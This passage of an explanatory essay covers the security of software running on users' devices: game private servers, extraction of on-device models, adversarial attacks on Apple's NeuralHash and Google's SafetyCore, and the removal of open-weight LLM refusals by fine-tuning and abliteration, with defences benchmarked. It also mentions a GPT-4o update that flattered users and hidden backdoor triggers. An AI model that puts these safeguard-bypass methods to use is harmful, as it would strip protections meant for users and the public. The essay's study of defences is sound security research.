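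The injunction also forbids the defendants to give the client, the source code or the social media accounts to anyone else, including for a "successor", according to PCGamesN. Slashdot reports that Blizzard has since sued over another server, Project Ascension, alleging that it made millions of dollars from selling in-game currency.

Lawsuits have worked better against these private servers than against the anonymous people who crack Denuvo. A cracker can publish a file and disappear, but the operator of a private server has to keep a machine running at an address players can find, and often collects money. Outsiders who copy a hosted service and host the copy themselves take on some of the original operator's exposure.

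The South Korean publisher NCSoft closed *City of Heroes*, an online superhero game, in November 2012. A small group obtained the original server code and secretly ran the game for about six years. After their server became public knowledge in April 2019, the code soon spread, and volunteers opened servers that anyone could join. Because they had the code, they didn't have to estimate the game's rules. In January 2024, NCSoft gave the largest of these projects, Homecoming, a licence to continue. Homecoming had no official version to compete with, whereas Blizzard was still selling subscriptions when it sued Turtle WoW.

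### Outages, running costs and shutdowns

Moving a game to a server creates problems for paying customers. *SimCity* suffered weeks of interruptions and lost progress, according to GamesRadar, and Maxis temporarily switched off its fastest game speed to reduce the load. On PC, an "Error 37" message kept people out of *Diablo III* in the days after release, according to Gameranx. The makers of both games could have built them to run entirely on a customer's computer.

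A publisher can stop spending money on a game after selling it, but a server needs machines, staff and repairs every month. Koster expects companies to close servers as soon as they could earn more by doing something else, which can happen before a game loses money. He still thinks the business advantages far outweigh the disadvantages, and he expected EA to learn from *SimCity* to run its servers better rather than give them up.

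A customer's copy may become useless when the server closes. Sims (2026) reports in *Stop Killing Games lost its biggest battle despite 1.3 million signatures* that Ubisoft's racing game *The Crew* had reached 12 million players when the company switched off its servers, and that some had bought boxed copies shortly before. An attacker can keep an abandoned game playable by removing its licence check, but if the game relies on an authoritative server, the copy may contain no check whose removal would make it work.

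### Stop Killing Games

The closure of *The Crew* prompted Ross Scott, who makes videos about games, to start Stop Killing Games. The campaign asks lawmakers to require publishers to leave the games they sell playable in some form after support ends. A publisher could provide an offline mode or let customers run their own servers. The campaign's petition to the European Commission collected 1,294,188 verified signatures, more than the million needed for a formal answer.

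Ubisoft and two trade associations, Video Games Europe and the Entertainment Software Association, replied that customers buy only a licence and that developers should not have to maintain servers for ever. According to Sims, the campaign objected that it had never asked them to. The remaining dispute is over who pays for the conversion. Converting *SimCity*, whose designers had not planned for it, took a team more than half a year. A studio that planned an ending from the start could presumably spend less, but nobody has published figures for comparable games.

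On 16 June 2026, the Commission declined to propose a law. Mondaq's *European Commission Stops Short Of Imposing Mandatory Requirements* explains that the Commission thought a duty to keep games playable would be disproportionate, mainly because copyright lets owners decide how long a licence lasts and because consumer law already offers remedies. These remedies sometimes include a proportionate refund. In The Brussels Times' *EU faces tension over videogame ‘end-of-life’ rules as players demand change*, commissioner Michael McGrath says players should get money back if a game ends earlier than the contract stated or than they could reasonably expect. The Commission promised talks by the end of the year on a voluntary code of conduct, which might include warnings at the point of sale.

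It also worried about trade secrets and the security of private servers, according to Digitec's *The ‘Stop Killing Games’ initiative has failed in the EU*. The concern has some basis, because a publisher that releases its server software lets anyone study it offline, and a flaw they find might also be exploitable in newer games that use the same code. But a publisher could also meet the demand by giving a retired game an offline mode, which need not reveal the software that runs its live games.

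The UK government had taken a similar position when Parliament debated a petition in November 2025. It had no plans to change consumer law on disabled games, though sellers must obey the existing rules. Techdirt's *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU* (2026) reports that the campaign now wants to add its demand to the Digital Fairness Act, a package of EU consumer rules still under discussion. The campaign also supports a California bill that would require 60 days' notice before a shutdown. The state Assembly passed the bill by 43 votes to 16 in May 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

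## AI models shipped on phones and computers

Game publishers have moved rules and records onto their servers, but many makers of AI models ship the models to users' devices. An on-device model runs on the user's phone or computer, which also stores its weights. It responds without waiting for a network, works offline, and lets people keep private photos and messages on the device. It also saves the maker money, because the user supplies the processor and the electricity.

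In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) looked for on-device and hosted models in 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. They found 1,468 apps with on-device models, 1,341 that used hosted models from Google, Amazon or Baidu, and 182 that used both. The hosted models mostly handled speech and text. Apps tended to run live camera tasks on the phone, such as face recognition and liveness detection, which checks that a real person, not a photograph, is in front of the camera.

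When a model runs on a user's device, its maker loses the logs, rate limits and bans that protect a hosted service, and an attacker can use the weights to calculate inputs that fool the model. Any filter that checks the model's inputs or answers must also ship with the app unless it runs on a server, and an attacker can study or delete a filter on their own device.

### How people extract a model

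A model's weights are hard to interpret but often easy to find and run. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine explain in *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) that an ordinary program ships as processor instructions, while a model usually ships as a data file that lists its layers and weights in a standard format. A separate library, called the inference engine, reads the file and does the calculations. App makers rely on a few of these engines, most of them open source, and each format has known markers that a search tool can look for.

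In the simplest case, the app package contains the model file unencrypted, and anyone who unpacks the app can copy it. Some apps encrypt the file or download it after installation. But the decrypted weights have to be in memory while the model runs, and someone who controls the phone can copy them from there.

Phone models often store each weight as a small whole number to save space, which engineers call quantisation. Guyomard and colleagues point out that this does not protect the model. The file also contains a scale s and an offset z, which turn each stored number q back into an approximate weight w:

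w ≈ s · (q − z)

If s is 0.02 and z is 3, the file stores a weight of 0.507 as 28, and the formula turns 28 back into 0.50. In the model that Guyomard and colleagues rebuilt this way, the rounding made no significant difference.

### What the app surveys found

Sun and colleagues detected encryption by measuring how evenly each file used the 256 possible byte values. An encrypted file uses them about equally often and scores close to the maximum of 8 bits per byte, while unencrypted model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. By this test, 602 of the 1,468 apps, or 41 percent, shipped their models without encryption. The share was 74 percent on Google Play, which supplied only 178 of the apps.

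The researchers reported a 66 percent success rate against encrypted models, based on a much smaller test. They chose 82 apps, spent up to two hours on each, and got the model to run in 29. They extracted models from 18 of those 29, which is 62 percent, not 66. Some of the remaining apps would not start the model without a local phone number or bank account, so a registration check on a server blocked the researchers even though the model was on their own phone. But many developers buy the same model from one supplier, and the 18 extracted models appeared in 347 apps.

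Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors. Five replied, and two of those said they had no practical way to protect their models. The researchers estimate that a thief saves about $770,000 in development costs, but $725,000 of this is the assumed salaries of five engineers for a year. Licence fees are a firmer guide to what a thief saves. Face++, a supplier of face-recognition software, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline.

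Later researchers automated more of the work. *DEMISTIFY* (Ren and Zuo, April 2024) presented a tool that finds the model in an app, isolates the code that uses it, and writes scripts to steal and reuse it. Reusing the app's own code this way is a form of code lifting. The tool ran successfully on 1,250 of 1,511 popular Google Play apps, or 83 percent. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of the field, cites a larger study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps.

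Encryption still defeats some tools. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method of Sun and colleagues failed on nearly half of the encrypted models tested in several apps. Some of the extracted copies lacked the input and output descriptions needed to use them, and some apps decrypted their models with unfamiliar code. Huang and colleagues solved the first problem by recording the data that the app exchanged with its model. They then extracted, altered and reinserted models in 327 of 403 Google Play apps (81 percent). In five apps described in detail, including an encrypted skin-cancer detector, extraction took about a minute at most.

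These percentages show that extraction was practical for a large share of apps throughout the period from 2020 to 2025. They are not comparable enough to tell whether protection improved, because each team chose its apps and defined success differently.

### Security models studied offline

Copying a security model can help people get past it, whereas copying a photo filter mainly hurts its owner's business. In July 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber announced a way to bypass the malware detector made by Cylance, which BlackBerry owned. The researchers took apart the product, which ran a machine-learning model on the customer's computer, and found that it gave special treatment to certain familiar programs, including an online game. When they added text from the game's program file to the end of malicious files, the files still worked but usually passed as harmless. Cylance confirmed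 the weakness and promised customers an update within days, though it denied that the bypass was universal.

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known child sexual abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. A model called NeuralHash would reduce each photo to a 96-bit code for comparison with the codes of known images. Less than two weeks later, a developer published instructions for extracting a version of the model that was already in Apple's operating systems. Within a day, someone else had made a meaningless grey image with the same code as a photograph of a dog. Finding such a match by random trials would take about 2⁹⁶ attempts, but someone with the model's weights can use gradients to approach it step by step.

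Apple replied that this was not the final version of NeuralHash and that its plan did not rely on NeuralHash alone. The system would flag an account only after about 30 matches, and a server would then check the images with a second, secret hash before a person looked at them. An outsider with an iPhone could not test images against that second hash offline. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. Many critics had objected to any scanning of photos on people's devices, so the false matches were at most part of the reason.

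In November 2024, Google introduced SafetyCore, an Android service that recognises sensitive images. Google Messages uses it to blur pictures that appear to contain nudity. Guyomard and colleagues found the model unencrypted among the service's files, converted it into a form that allows gradient calculations, and altered three harmless pictures with projected gradient descent. Google Messages blurred all three. The researchers say the same method would let explicit pictures through, but they did not show this for ethical reasons.

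That claim is plausible, because the attacker only has to reverse the goal of the calculation. But three harmless pictures are not enough to support the further claim that an attacker could bypass the filter completely with any image. The researchers also had to save the pictures in a format that kept every pixel, because ordinary JPEG compression would have removed some of the changes. Their paper does not report how long the work took or how Google responded.

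When a filter protects a phone's owner, the danger comes from a sender who practices fooling the filter on one phone, then sends the picture to another phone running the same model. The sender has an exact copy of the model, so they avoid most of the uncertainty of working with a surrogate. The owner gains little by fooling the filter.

In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems and found readable weights in 368. One of the models, a filter for text messages, sorted all 20 test messages correctly. When the researchers inserted invisible characters between the letters, its answer changed for 13 of them. Even without the invisible characters, Apple's filters labelled eight or nine of ten phishing messages as ordinary business messages. These samples are too small to give a reliable error rate, and the researchers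 did not check where an iPhone would have displayed the messages.

A spammer could have discovered the invisible characters by sending a few texts to their own phone. But Agyemang and colleagues also compared more than 77,000 predictions across Apple's models, and Apple had no log where it could have noticed them.

The same researchers changed 16 bytes in a model that helps decide which suggestions an iPhone displays, and reversed its answer on seven of eight test inputs. The software ran the altered model without checking it. The researchers did this on a virtual test phone after removing its usual restrictions. A restart restored the original file because Apple protects the system files as a whole. Apple declined the team's three reports about other problems (a crash and two leaks of internal information), saying they did not cross a security boundary. The team did not report the filter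 or the altered weights.

### Language models on the device

Google has built a small language model, Gemini Nano, into some phones and its Chrome browser, and Apple supplies one with its operating systems. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for mobile AI, reports that Google's Gemma 4 family also includes two versions for phones. Google publishes Gemma's weights, so nobody has to extract them. Theft of a secret model can be expensive for its developer, since a language model may cost millions of dollars to develop, according to *TZ-LLM* (2025), which describes a way to protect such models on phones.

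Some of a language model's safeguards are in its weights, because its maker has trained it to refuse certain requests. Others are separate filters and instructions. When all the safeguards and requests stay on the device, the phone maker has no record of attacks to use in improving the safeguards.

Little direct evidence exists about how people misuse these models. As of July 2026, Huang and colleagues found that research on mobile AI security had concentrated on image models, and they listed jailbreaks and prompt injection against on-device language models as subjects for future work. Research on language models has dealt more with theft.

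A phone model's small size probably limits how much it could help someone plan serious harm, and a person with a more powerful computer can download a larger open-weight model instead. The greater risk may come from the model's access to the phone's data and apps. Huang and colleagues warn that malicious text could cause an AI assistant to leak private data or misuse other apps. An attacker could test this text offline on a copy of the same model and send only the version that works. A small model that can read and send someone's messages could therefore do that person more harm than a larger one without such access.

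### What the defences cost

Several research groups have measured the cost of protecting a model on a phone. Huang and colleagues collected these figures in their 2026 survey:

| Design | Method | Reported protection | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | Disguises the model's layers and weights | Structural similarity to the original falls to 0.67 | About 1% more time, 20% more memory and 3.2–59.8 MB of extra app size |
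| DynaMO | Mixes operations and transforms weights | Extracted weights fall from 98.76% to 52.52% | 28.1% more memory |
| MMGuard | Ties the model to one app's key | Stolen or altered models do not work properly | Start-up takes 50–69% longer |
| *TZ-LLM* | Runs the whole language model in a TEE | The operating system cannot read the weights | First word takes 5.2–28.3% longer, later words 1.3–4.9% |
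| ArrowCloak | Sends disguised weights to the graphics processor | Weight directions move over 900 times further from the originals | 46% more time than the same split without a disguise |

The designers tested on different models and devices, so the rows are not directly comparable. The first two designs add modest overhead, but a disguised model still has to give the right answers, and an attacker can watch it run. The ModelObfuscator team later found that this kind of observation could defeat their design, and built DynaMO in response. Even with DynaMO, an attacker could still extract about half the weights. MMGuard worked on 37 of 43 apps, but its check runs on the phone, where an attacker can try to remove it.

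Sun and colleagues had thought it impractical to run a whole model inside a phone's TEE, partly because 54 percent of the apps they studied used the graphics processor. *TZ-LLM* addresses this by giving the protected program access to the phone's AI processor. This protection still depends on the TEE withstanding attacks on its hardware. Huang and colleagues add that phones lack widely used tools for running an ordinary developer's model this way.

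Some designs keep only the lighter calculations in the TEE and send the large matrix multiplications to the graphics processor. To hide a weight matrix W from the phone's owner, the TEE first disguises it:

W̃ = (W + S + L) · D · Π

To disguise the weights, S changes a small share of them, L adds a pattern made from a few vectors, D multiplies each column by a secret factor, and Π shuffles the columns. The graphics processor multiplies the input by the disguised weights, W̃, and the trusted execution environment (TEE) corrects the result. The disguise has to be simple, because otherwise the correction would take as long as the original multiplication.

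*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the disguises in several published designs are special cases of this formula, and presents an attack on all of them. Suppose a column contains the weights 3 and 4, and D doubles it. The graphics processor receives 6 and 8. For the input (1, 1), it returns 14, which the TEE halves to get the correct answer, 7. But (6, 8) still points in the same direction as (3, 4).

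This helps an attacker because many companies start with a public model and train it further, which often leaves its columns pointing in similar directions. Suppose the public model has the columns (3.1, 3.9) and (4, −3). The disguised column is almost parallel to the first and at right angles to the second, so the attacker can tell where it belongs. The added pattern L partly hides the direction, but the TEE changes the disguise regularly, so the attacker can compare four versions and remove L. Training on a small set of the model's own answers then corrects most of the remaining errors.

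The attack produced close working copies of models protected by earlier designs, including ArrowCloak, so the 900-fold increase that ArrowCloak's designers had measured was a poor guide to its security. Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that mixes both rows and columns. On average, it reduced the accuracy of the attacker's copy to about what queries alone would allow. But they tested it only against their existing attack and do not claim that it would resist an attack designed to defeat it.

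An owner can also try to prove a theft afterwards. *THEMIS* adds a watermark that makes a model give chosen answers to secret test inputs, so the owner can query a suspicious app and look for those answers. The watermark worked in over 80 percent of trials, but when the researchers had no list of the model's labels, accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by as much as 12.76 percent. Huang and colleagues warn in their 2026 survey that a thief can hide the chosen answers by placing other software between the stolen model and its users, which leaves the owner with only black-box access to the model.

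### Splitting the work with a server

A maker can keep some weights secret by running the first layers on the phone and the remaining layers on a server. The phone sends the server the output of the first layers instead of the original photo or text. The maker can again log queries and ban accounts, and an attacker holds only part of the model. But the app no longer works offline, and the output sent to the server may still reveal private information.

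Splitting a language model between a device and a server can require a lot of network traffic and slow its answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the models Zhou and colleagues tested, represents each token with 1,536 numbers between layers. At two bytes per number, a 1,000-token prompt would require sending about 3 MB of data, compared with a few kilobytes for the text itself. The server would also have to help produce every token of the answer. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds, the network would add five seconds to a 100-token answer.

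It is often cheaper for a phone to handle routine requests and send only difficult or suspicious ones to a server. Apple's plan for NeuralHash worked roughly this way, and an attacker would have had to risk losing an account to test the server's second hash.

### The privacy case

If Google moved SafetyCore's image check to its servers, the company could log attempts to fool it, but people's private pictures would have to leave their phones. A mistake by the on-device filter shows someone an unwanted image, while a leak from the servers could expose the private pictures of millions of people. For this use, the privacy of checking images on the phone seems worth the greater risk of evasion.

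The case for running a model on the phone is weaker when an app checks a customer's identity. Sun and colleagues found more than 100 banking and loan apps with on-device models. They describe loan apps that compare a short video of the applicant with the photo on an identity card. A lender may need to receive the applicant's identity documents anyway, so a local check may add little privacy. If the lender trusts the phone's result, a dishonest applicant can study the model offline or alter the app to report success. The lender would be safer running at least part of the check on its own server.

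Running a model on the device does not guarantee privacy, because the app can still send the model's output elsewhere. This was a large part of the objection to Apple's photo scanning. But outsiders can examine a shipped model and the app around it, as they did with NeuralHash and SafetyCore. Users of a hosted service usually have to trust the provider's description of what happens to their data.

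## Open-weight language models

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes the weights, so people can get a copy without extracting it from a phone. Of the safeguards around a hosted model, the download includes only those built into the weights, and anyone who downloads the model can alter them.

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Users can't change the weights that produce them | Users can train or edit them away |
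| Classifiers on queries and replies | The provider runs them on every exchange | Users can leave them out |
| Logs | The provider can look for suspicious patterns | The developer sees nothing |
| Bans | The provider can close an account | Users don't need an account |
| Corrections | The provider can replace the model for everyone | Old copies keep working |

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, use two OpenAI models to illustrate how developers lose the ability to correct a model once they release its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the earlier version after outsiders found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three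 million times a month.

Many users of open-weight models rent access from a hosting company because the largest models need expensive hardware. The company can keep logs and ban customers, but a banned customer can go to another company or run the model privately.

### How people remove the safeguards

Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activity to remove its safeguards. One method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples. Businesses use it to adapt a model to their own work, while an attacker uses examples in which the model complies with harmful requests. This usually takes little training because the model already has the relevant knowledge, so the attacker only has to remove its tendency to refuse.

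A second method, known as abliteration, needs no training. Researchers have found that a model's refusals depend largely on a single direction in its internal activity, a pattern that separates the requests it refuses from those it answers. Someone with the weights can edit them to suppress that pattern. They also control the text that the model continues, so they can start its reply with a few words of agreement, and they can run the model without any separate filters.

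Removing the safety training from an open-weight model can take little money or time. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an older experiment that did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B, a fairly large model, for under $200 of computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that training on a few dozen examples can remove safeguards in minutes. Casper and colleagues say that even thousands of training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after a small batch of examples, may cost only tens of dollars.

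The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to alter a model themselves. But they can use an altered copy if someone else publishes one. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They also report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

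### Training a model to resist tampering

Some developers try to make refusals survive later changes to the weights. One method, TAR, simulates an attack during training. It fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model towards harmful answers, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would be less effective.

Another method, SEAM, tries to make the attack damage the model. Let g_harm be the gradient for harmful answers and g_benign the gradient for ordinary ones. SEAM trains the model to make

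cos(g_harm, g_benign)

as low as possible. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. At −1, each small step that makes the model better at harmful answers also makes it worse at ordinary ones, so the attacker should end up with a model that is willing to help but no longer competent.

Designers of defences against harmful fine-tuning often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps. According to Casper and colleagues, the best of them withstood only several hundred when other researchers tested them.

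*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common test to settle such disagreements. The researchers ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters, five of which included published defences. For each combination, they tried 40 sets of attack settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, an attack that ruined the model could seem successful. When the researchers maximised harmfulness alone, one model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59 to 18 percent.

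Harmfulness was scored from 0 to 1, based on how fully the answers complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing they were. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Two of the nine kinds of tampering used only harmless training data but still raised the scores, so a business can weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

TAR, the best of the five published defences, lowered the worst-case score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76. But the protected model scored only about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45 percent for the unprotected one. Some of its apparent resistance may therefore come from being less capable overall.

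Hossain and colleagues themselves also applied seven defences to three models, and none reliably withstood the full attacks. Two of the defences did better against a weaker attack limited to at most 64 training steps and 2 percent harmful examples, though a person with a downloaded copy has no reason to stop at 64 steps. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster, it reduced the weak attack's score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. Against the full attack, every version still scored at least 0.82.

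Most of the models were small, but in preliminary tests two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were about as easy to alter. The score covers only the text of the answers, and the researchers did not check whether the instructions would work.

### Attacks without training

Because TAR and SEAM are meant to resist fine-tuning, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried abliteration on them. They used Llama 3.1 8B and three sets of harmful requests:

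| Requests | SEAM, untouched | SEAM, abliterated | TAR, untouched | TAR, abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2% | 73% | 5% | 26% |
| AdvBench | 0% | 96% | 4% | 62% |
| HarmBench | 1% | 93% | 29% | 33% |

These percentages count a request as answered if any of 96 differently edited versions of the model answered it. When one version was chosen in advance, SEAM answered 58 percent of the BeaverTails requests, 84 percent of the AdvBench requests and 8 percent of the HarmBench requests. The higher figures are still realistic for an attacker who holds the weights, because trying 96 versions offline takes little compute and nobody sees the failures. However, the attacker must recognise which of the 96 answers is useful.

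The results are clear for SEAM but not for TAR. Elsewhere the paper reports 68 percent on AdvBench and 77 percent on HarmBench for TAR, using what it describes as the same full search. In a separate experiment, abliteration succeeded on 83 percent of BeaverTails requests instead of 26. TAR was harder to break than SEAM in the first experiment, but the paper doesn't establish by how much.

Kuo and colleagues then trained models to keep refusing after abliteration. On a small Gemma model, this cut the attack's success rate from 93 to 49 percent, but the model also began refusing 11 percent of harmless requests. When they added the same training to TAR on Llama 3.1 8B, abliteration still succeeded 67 percent of the time and fine-tuning 43 percent. They conclude that a model that suppresses dangerous knowledge without removing it will remain vulnerable to simple attacks.

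### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A developer can instead try to keep the model from ever acquiring the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. The filter used a keyword list to flag suspicious documents. The stricter version removed every flagged document, between 8 and 10 percent of the total, while the other used a small classifier to select which flagged documents to keep in the last stage of training. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

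The filtered models did about as well as the ordinary ones on general tests, but much worse on multiple-choice questions about the filtered subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models protected by later training. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the improvement at more than tenfold. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid one of the later defences, circuit breaking, but had no effect on the filtered models.

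The attack took 17 hours on two H200 processors, which would cost about $100 to rent if each were $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think obtaining good training material may be the greater obstacle. The research project that supplied their biology text had spent over $200,000 on its data and tests, and they estimate that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. Nobody has measured how much an attacker would need to spend.

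The filter doesn't help if the attacker supplies the missing facts. When the researchers put a relevant scientific summary in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, prevented this at first, but fine-tuning combined with a supplied text defeated every defence they tested. But a person who can find the right text could often read it without a model, so the test scores may overstate how much such an attack adds.

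The experiment also used fairly weak models and tested knowledge of facts instead of practical skill. Filtering seems less suited to preventing toxic language or a general willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on a few specialised documents. It is also harder to apply to hacking, because defending computer systems requires much of the same knowledge as attacking them.

The studies used different models and measures of success, so their results give only a rough comparison:

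| Defence | What it withstood | What defeated it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | Very little | Ten to a few dozen examples, or under $200 of computing |
| Best tamper-resistant training | Several hundred steps in outside tests | Longer fine-tuning |
| Tuned version of Booster | 64 steps with 2% harmful examples, on one of three models | Full-strength fine-tuning |
| SEAM | No dependable amount | Abliteration, without any training |
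| Filtered training data | Up to 10,000 steps, or roughly $100 of computing | Relevant text in the prompt |

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

A developer that can't prevent tampering can still find out what a tampered model could do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be harmful before releasing it in August 2025. The researchers assumed an attacker who had expert staff and could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

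The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero with little or no loss of ability. They then trained one version on biology problems, giving it a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. They compared the results with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

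The altered gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the others. In four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a competing open-weight model, with a browser. Across OpenAI's own tests in both fields, it did worse than o3 overall. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the altered model did not reach the High level in either field.

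OpenAI had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and it set the threshold and most of the tests. But its attack was much stronger than a typical attacker's, because it used the company's own training methods. OpenAI also attacked only its own model, and other open-weight models might have improved after a similar attack. If so, gpt-oss may have added even less to what was already available than the comparison suggests.

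The test also gives some evidence about filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology material in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. O'Brien and colleagues had tried to remove all such material, and halving it may be too little, since a model can learn a fact from the documents that remain.

Few developers report tampering tests. Casper and colleagues examined documents for ten widely downloaded families of language models, each from a different developer, released between January and October 2025. Only OpenAI reported a tampering test. Six of the ten developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned training models to resist tampering. Developers may have run tests without reporting them.

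### Research, audits and competition

Publishing weights also has large benefits. Hospitals and companies can run a model on their own machines without sending private records to a provider. Smaller firms can build products without depending on a few suppliers, and people can adapt a model to a language that its developer neglected. Security teams can use an open-weight model to look for flaws in their own systems. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists these benefits and adds that open weights let people outside a few rich countries and companies take part in AI development. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models.

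Most of the research in this section also needed the weights. Outsiders could not have tested TAR or abliteration through a service that only returned text. Casper and others make this argument about audits in a 2024 paper, "Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits", which Hossain and colleagues cite. If an auditor sends 10,000 queries and gets no dangerous answer, the model may lack the ability or may only be refusing. An auditor with the weights can remove the refusals and test whether the model has the ability.

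A failed attack does not show that other attacks would fail. O'Brien and colleagues say that their tests set a lower limit on the worst a model could do, because someone else might find a stronger method.

A developer can give auditors the weights without publishing them. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Selected security partners tested it first, then more people got access through a hosted service, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. In a staged release, early testers can find faults while the company can still correct them. But the developer chooses who gets early access, and it may not choose its harshest critics. Publishing the weights lets anyone check the developer's claims, including researchers the developer would have turned away.

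The stronger reasons for publishing a model's weights are therefore privacy, competition and independence from the developer. The case against publishing them gets stronger as the model becomes more capable of serious harm, because the developer can't observe or stop misuse. Developers can watermark a model to help trace altered copies, but Casper and colleagues report that common changes, such as fine-tuning or storing the weights less precisely, can make current watermarks undetectable.

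Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a new model with. If people can already get the same help from a search engine or an older open-weight model, another release adds little risk. OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning when it published gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues accept the comparison but warn that many small increases can add up. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of models could pass every comparison and still raise the total risk a great deal.

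### The months between hosted and open models

Estimates vary on how far the best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones. Casper and colleagues give 6 to 12 months, while the *Singapore Consensus*, published in August 2026, says "only several months". A 2024 report by the research group Epoch AI, which Hossain and colleagues cite, found a lag of 5 to 22 months depending on the benchmark. These figures all rest on research from 2024 or 2025, so the current gap could be different. General benchmarks are also weak evidence of the gap in a particular dangerous skill.

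The lag between hosted and open-weight models limits how long a hosted model's safeguards can delay an attacker. Suppose that in January a hosted model becomes able to give serious help with a cyberattack, and its classifiers, logging and bans keep every attacker from getting that help. If open-weight models trail by six months, an attacker can download one with the same ability in July and remove its refusals.

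Defenders can use that time to find flaws in important software with the hosted model, for example, and repair them before attackers get a comparable model. Tse and colleagues include this kind of preparation, which they call societal resilience, in their method for deciding whether a release is safe. They also recommend a lower limit on dangerous abilities for open-weight models than for hosted ones, since the developer can't add safeguards after release. A delay helps less if the defence takes years, as it might when hospitals have to replace old equipment.

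The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to use an open-weight model as a surrogate to find flaws in similar hosted models.

### Fine-tuning on the provider's machines

Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer uploads training examples, and the company changes the weights without handing them over. Customers can tamper with the model this way, but the company can observe it.

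*The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 study that undermined GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service, for less than $0.20. The paper argues that restricting open weights therefore does not fix the underlying weakness. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* agrees that the weakness affects both kinds of model, but says that exploiting it is far cheaper when the weights are public. The prices quoted in the two papers don't support that claim, since the hosted attack cost less than a thousandth of the $200 limit given for Llama 2-Chat 70B. However, the prices are for models of different sizes, and the $0.20 excludes the cost of a banned account.

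The more important difference is that the provider of a hosted model can intervene after a customer uploads examples, but cannot intervene once someone has downloaded a copy. With a hosted model, it can inspect the examples, reject the job, test the altered model before the customer uses it, and run its usual classifiers on every reply. If it discovers the tampering later, it can delete the altered model and ban the customer.

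Hossain and colleagues describe ways attackers can try to hide harmful training, such as mixing a few harmful examples into ordinary data or training the model to misbehave only when it receives a hidden signal. A provider that checks each example separately may miss both, but it can limit the number of training steps and reject data in which it finds too many harmful examples. The weaker attack in *TamperBench*, with 64 steps and 2 percent harmful data, resembles what might get through such limits, and Booster gave one model substantial protection against it. A defence that fails on a downloaded copy may therefore still be useful on the provider's own machines, although a limit as low as 64 steps would also prevent many customers from training the model properly for their own work.
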